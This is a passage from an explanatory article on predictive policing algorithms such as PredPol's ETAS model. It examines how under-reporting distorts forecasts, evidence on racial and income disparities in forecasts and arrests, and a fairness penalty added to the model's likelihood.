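The last column gives expected crimes per cell per day in the simulation, which used a scaled-down population. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to get a patrol. When the researchers fitted the model to all crimes, reported or not, the threshold for a patrol was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hotspots. A simple moving average of past counts produced similar distortions, so the problem is not unique to ETAS.

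Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate can correct for some of the unreported crime. This brought the number of flagged cells in most districts close to the correct figure, but the model often flagged the wrong cells within them. Where 13 per cent of victims report, a cell with eight crimes has a one-in-three chance of recording none, and dividing that zero by the reporting rate leaves it at zero. A prediction box is 44 times smaller than these cells and would contain far fewer crimes, so chance would distort its count even more.

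The simulation is a favourable test in one respect, because the fitted model closely resembled the one that generated the data. It assumes that reporting never changes and that patrols affect neither crime nor reporting. Usaquén, the district that lost the most hotspots, is one of the wealthiest in Bogotá, while Kennedy, which gained some, is working and lower class, so the results do not show that uneven reporting systematically harms the poor.

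### Fitting ETAS to incomplete records

Unrecorded crimes also tend to lower the triggering that EM estimates. If each burglary triggers 0.2 others on average and victims report half of all burglaries, each recorded burglary leads to only about 0.11 other recorded burglaries, either directly or through a chain of unrecorded ones.

Das, Banerjee and Sun (2025), in *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data*, fitted the Bogotá simulation by EM and compared the estimates with the values that had generated the crimes. Their θ is not a branching ratio. In their formula it multiplies a bell curve in space whose volume is 2πσ², where σ is the typical distance between a crime and one it triggers, and not 1. The branching ratio is therefore 2πσ²θ. (A true branching ratio of 15 would make crime explode.)

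| Quantity | True value | EM estimate from six years of reported crime |
|---|---|---|
| θ as printed | 15 | 0.83 |
| Spread σ, in map units | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Branching ratio 2πσ²θ | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Average delay | 5 days | 25 days |
| Background rate | 100 | 4.5 |

With the fitted values, a new crime initially raises the expected number of further crimes by about 0.01 a day, instead of 0.19. The forecast would barely change after a new burglary, and that small change would be spread over weeks.

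Under-reporting explains only part of this error. Before the simulation deleted unreported crimes, it had already deleted others to match each district's population and victimisation rate. The true parameters imply a total crime rate about 280 times as high as the fitted ones do, whereas reporting rates of 13 to 33 per cent would account for only a three- to eightfold difference. The table shows that EM can fail badly on thinned data, but non-reporting alone would cause a much smaller error.

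Das and colleagues propose a method that does not need the likelihood. Their program simulates crimes from trial parameters and deletes some according to each district's reporting rate. A neural network is trained to distinguish the result from the actual records, and the program adjusts the parameters until the network can barely distinguish them. With the simulated Bogotá data, the fitted model agreed with the true one on eight of the ten cells with the most crime. Over 27 parameter combinations, including this one, the average was about seven and a half.

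That test used the top cells for reported crime. A force that patrolled those cells would still go where people report most, unless it also divided out the reporting rates, which the method takes as known. The method also learned from 10,000 simulated histories of the same city, while a real police force has only one history to learn from. The paper proves that the pattern of reporting could in principle be learned from the data, but the proof assumes that background crime follows a single bell curve around one point, which is true of few cities.

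### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

All of this evidence comes from simulations. PredPol's founders also had real data, because their Los Angeles trial had randomly assigned days to the software's map or the analyst's. In 2018 the founders, Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler, worked with Matthew Valasik to compare arrests under the two conditions. According to The Markup, people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whichever map officers had. Akpinar and colleagues report that arrests were more frequent in the predicted places, but no more frequent than elsewhere after the founders adjusted for the amount of crime.

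The random assignment makes the comparison between the software and the analysts fair, but it cannot show that either was unbiased, because both used the same police records. The adjustment for crime also relies on police records. If patrols have inflated a neighbourhood's recorded crime, dividing its arrests by that figure makes the arrest rate look lower than it is.

### The leaked forecasts, by race and income

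The Markup compared forecasts for 38 US police forces with census data on residents. The smallest areas with recent figures were block groups, which have 600 to 3,000 residents and are much larger than a prediction box. In each city or county, the reporters compared residents of the 5 per cent of block groups that had the most forecasts with the population as a whole.

| Group | Places where the group's share was higher in the most-targeted areas |
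|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 of 38 |
| Latino residents | 21 of 38 |
| Asian residents | 13 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 |
| Households earning under $45,000 | 27 of 38 |
| Households earning over $200,000 | 8 of 38 |

If forecasts fell without regard to who lived in an area, each group's share would be higher in roughly half of the places, or 19. The figures for white residents and wealthy households are far too low to be chance, but the figure for Latino residents is consistent with chance. The Markup's headline figure is that Black or Latino residents were over-represented in 32 places. If that counts every place where either group was over-represented, it is less striking than it looks, because chance alone would produce that result in about three-quarters of places if the two groups' shares were independent.

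Typical differences were moderate. In the most-targeted areas, the Black share of the population averaged 28 per cent higher than in the whole jurisdiction, and the white share 17 per cent lower. Across all block groups, the median correlation between the number of forecasts and the Black share was only 0.16, and for low-income households 0.27. In a few places, the forecasts were extreme. In Jacksonville, Texas, the software forecast 3,276 assaults at one public housing complex in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said the Jacksonville force had set up too many shifts, which duplicated the forecasts.

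The differences were larger when the reporters looked at single blocks. They found 46 mostly white block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census, which gives block-level figures. In 36 of them, the forecasts fell most often on blocks with a higher Black or Latino share than the block group as a whole. The general pattern did not hold in a few jurisdictions, partly because forecasts fell on shopping-centre car parks in white, affluent areas.

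MacDonald replied that areas got more boxes because their residents reported more crime. This may well be true of burglary and robbery. The Markup's analysis cannot rule it out, because it compared forecasts with population rather than with an independent measure of crime. The analysis shows who would have faced more patrols if officers had followed the forecasts, but not whether the forecasts were wrong.

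The reporters also looked for an effect on arrests in the 11 places that supplied arrest records. The most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the rest of each place, but arrests there were no more common on days with a forecast than on days without one. Officers may not have acted on the forecasts. The boxes tended to stay in the same spots, which also leaves few days without a forecast for comparison.

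### What happened inside the boxes

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) compares boxes that officers saw with similar boxes that they did not, in an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people. Until 20 November 2019, officers there received 24 boxes per district and shift, based on assault, robbery, car theft, theft from cars and reports of gunfire. The department then added home and commercial burglary, which changed the boxes officers received. PredPol's software kept producing the old list in the background, so Jabri could see which boxes officers would otherwise have received.

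She compared boxes on the old list before and after the change, adjusting for each box's average crime, its recent crime and trends in its district. Officers were supposed to visit the boxes between calls, but the department kept no record of where they went. The estimates therefore measure the effect of putting a box on the list, whether or not officers visited it.

| Outcome, per 1,000 boxes and shifts | Average in listed boxes | Effect of sending the box to officers |
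|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | −2.9 |
| The same, including the eight surrounding boxes | 25.3 | −4.8 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 |
| Calls about gunfire | 0.5 | +0.6 |

The direction of the effects is more credible than their size. The estimated fall in serious crime is about 30 per cent, and the surrounding boxes show no sign that crime moved next door. But the 95 per cent interval runs from almost nothing to a fall of 5.8, or more than half. A second method gave a 64 per cent fall, which is hard to believe from patrols fitted in between emergency calls. The size of the rise in gunfire calls cannot be taken literally either, because it is larger than the average number of such calls in those boxes.

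Patrols can create feedback in either direction. Where they prevent crime, a listed box records less of it and moves down the ranking. Calls about gunfire were an input to the forecasts, so if patrols lead to more of those calls, a listed box moves up. Both kinds of feedback can occur in the same list, and which is stronger depends on the crimes a police force chooses to include. Traffic incidents, where officers have the most discretion, were not an input in this jurisdiction.

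Jabri also found that listing a box reduced arrests of white people for serious violent crime, but found no clear fall for Black people. She compared each change with the arrests that would have happened anyway. The evidence that the two groups differed was weak in the boxes themselves (p = 0.085) and stronger when she included the surrounding boxes (p = 0.019). She found no significant difference for burglary or car theft.

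Arrests in traffic incidents also rose disproportionately for Black people, though the evidence for the rise itself was marginal. The violent-crime result is hard to interpret, because a fall in arrests of white people could mean that patrols deterred white offenders more or that officers treated suspects differently. The traffic result is more direct evidence of how officers behave once they are in a box. The estimates cover one jurisdiction and come from a draft dated March 2023.

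### A fairness penalty on the likelihood

A team led by one of PredPol's founders studied the disparity in 2018 using data from Indianapolis. According to The Markup, they estimated that if police had used the algorithm there, Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers then changed how they fitted the algorithm so that its forecasts would spread patrols more evenly.

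The idea is to subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood when the forecasts treat groups differently. A simple version is

$$\ell_{\text{fair}}=\ell-\chi\sum_{g<h}\left(\bar\lambda_g-\bar\lambda_h\right)^2$$

Here λ̄ for each group is the average forecast intensity where its members live, and the sum runs over all pairs of groups. The number χ sets the strength of the penalty. When χ is zero, the fit is the ordinary one, and as χ grows, the forecasts for different groups move closer together.

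Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal populations, each made up of a single group, and recorded 30 and 10 crimes last month. The ordinary fit expects 30 and 10 again, and patrols allocated in proportion would spend 75 per cent of their time in the first neighbourhood. With χ at 0.01, the fitted values become 24.4 and 13.0, and the first neighbourhood's share falls to 65 per cent. With a very large χ, both values are 20 and the patrols split evenly.

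The penalty makes patrols match recorded crime less closely. If next month's records repeat last month's, the chance that a patrol is in the same neighbourhood as a given crime falls from 62.5 per cent without the penalty to 58 per cent with χ at 0.01, and to 50 per cent with an even split. The Indianapolis researchers also found that their adjustment reduced accuracy, though they thought the result might still be more accurate than human predictions.

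Whether the loss matters depends on how accurately the records reflect crime. If the first neighbourhood really has three times as much crime, the penalty takes protection away from its residents. If half of its 30 records exist only because officers were always there, the penalty moves the forecast closer to the truth. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because it responds to the gap between groups, not its cause. Setting χ is therefore a political decision about how to share patrols. The penalty also requires data on race, which PredPol advertised that its software did not use.

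PredPol did not adopt the change. MacDonald told The Markup that it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". The company also did not send the study to police forces that used its software, on the grounds that the researchers had worked independently of PredPol.
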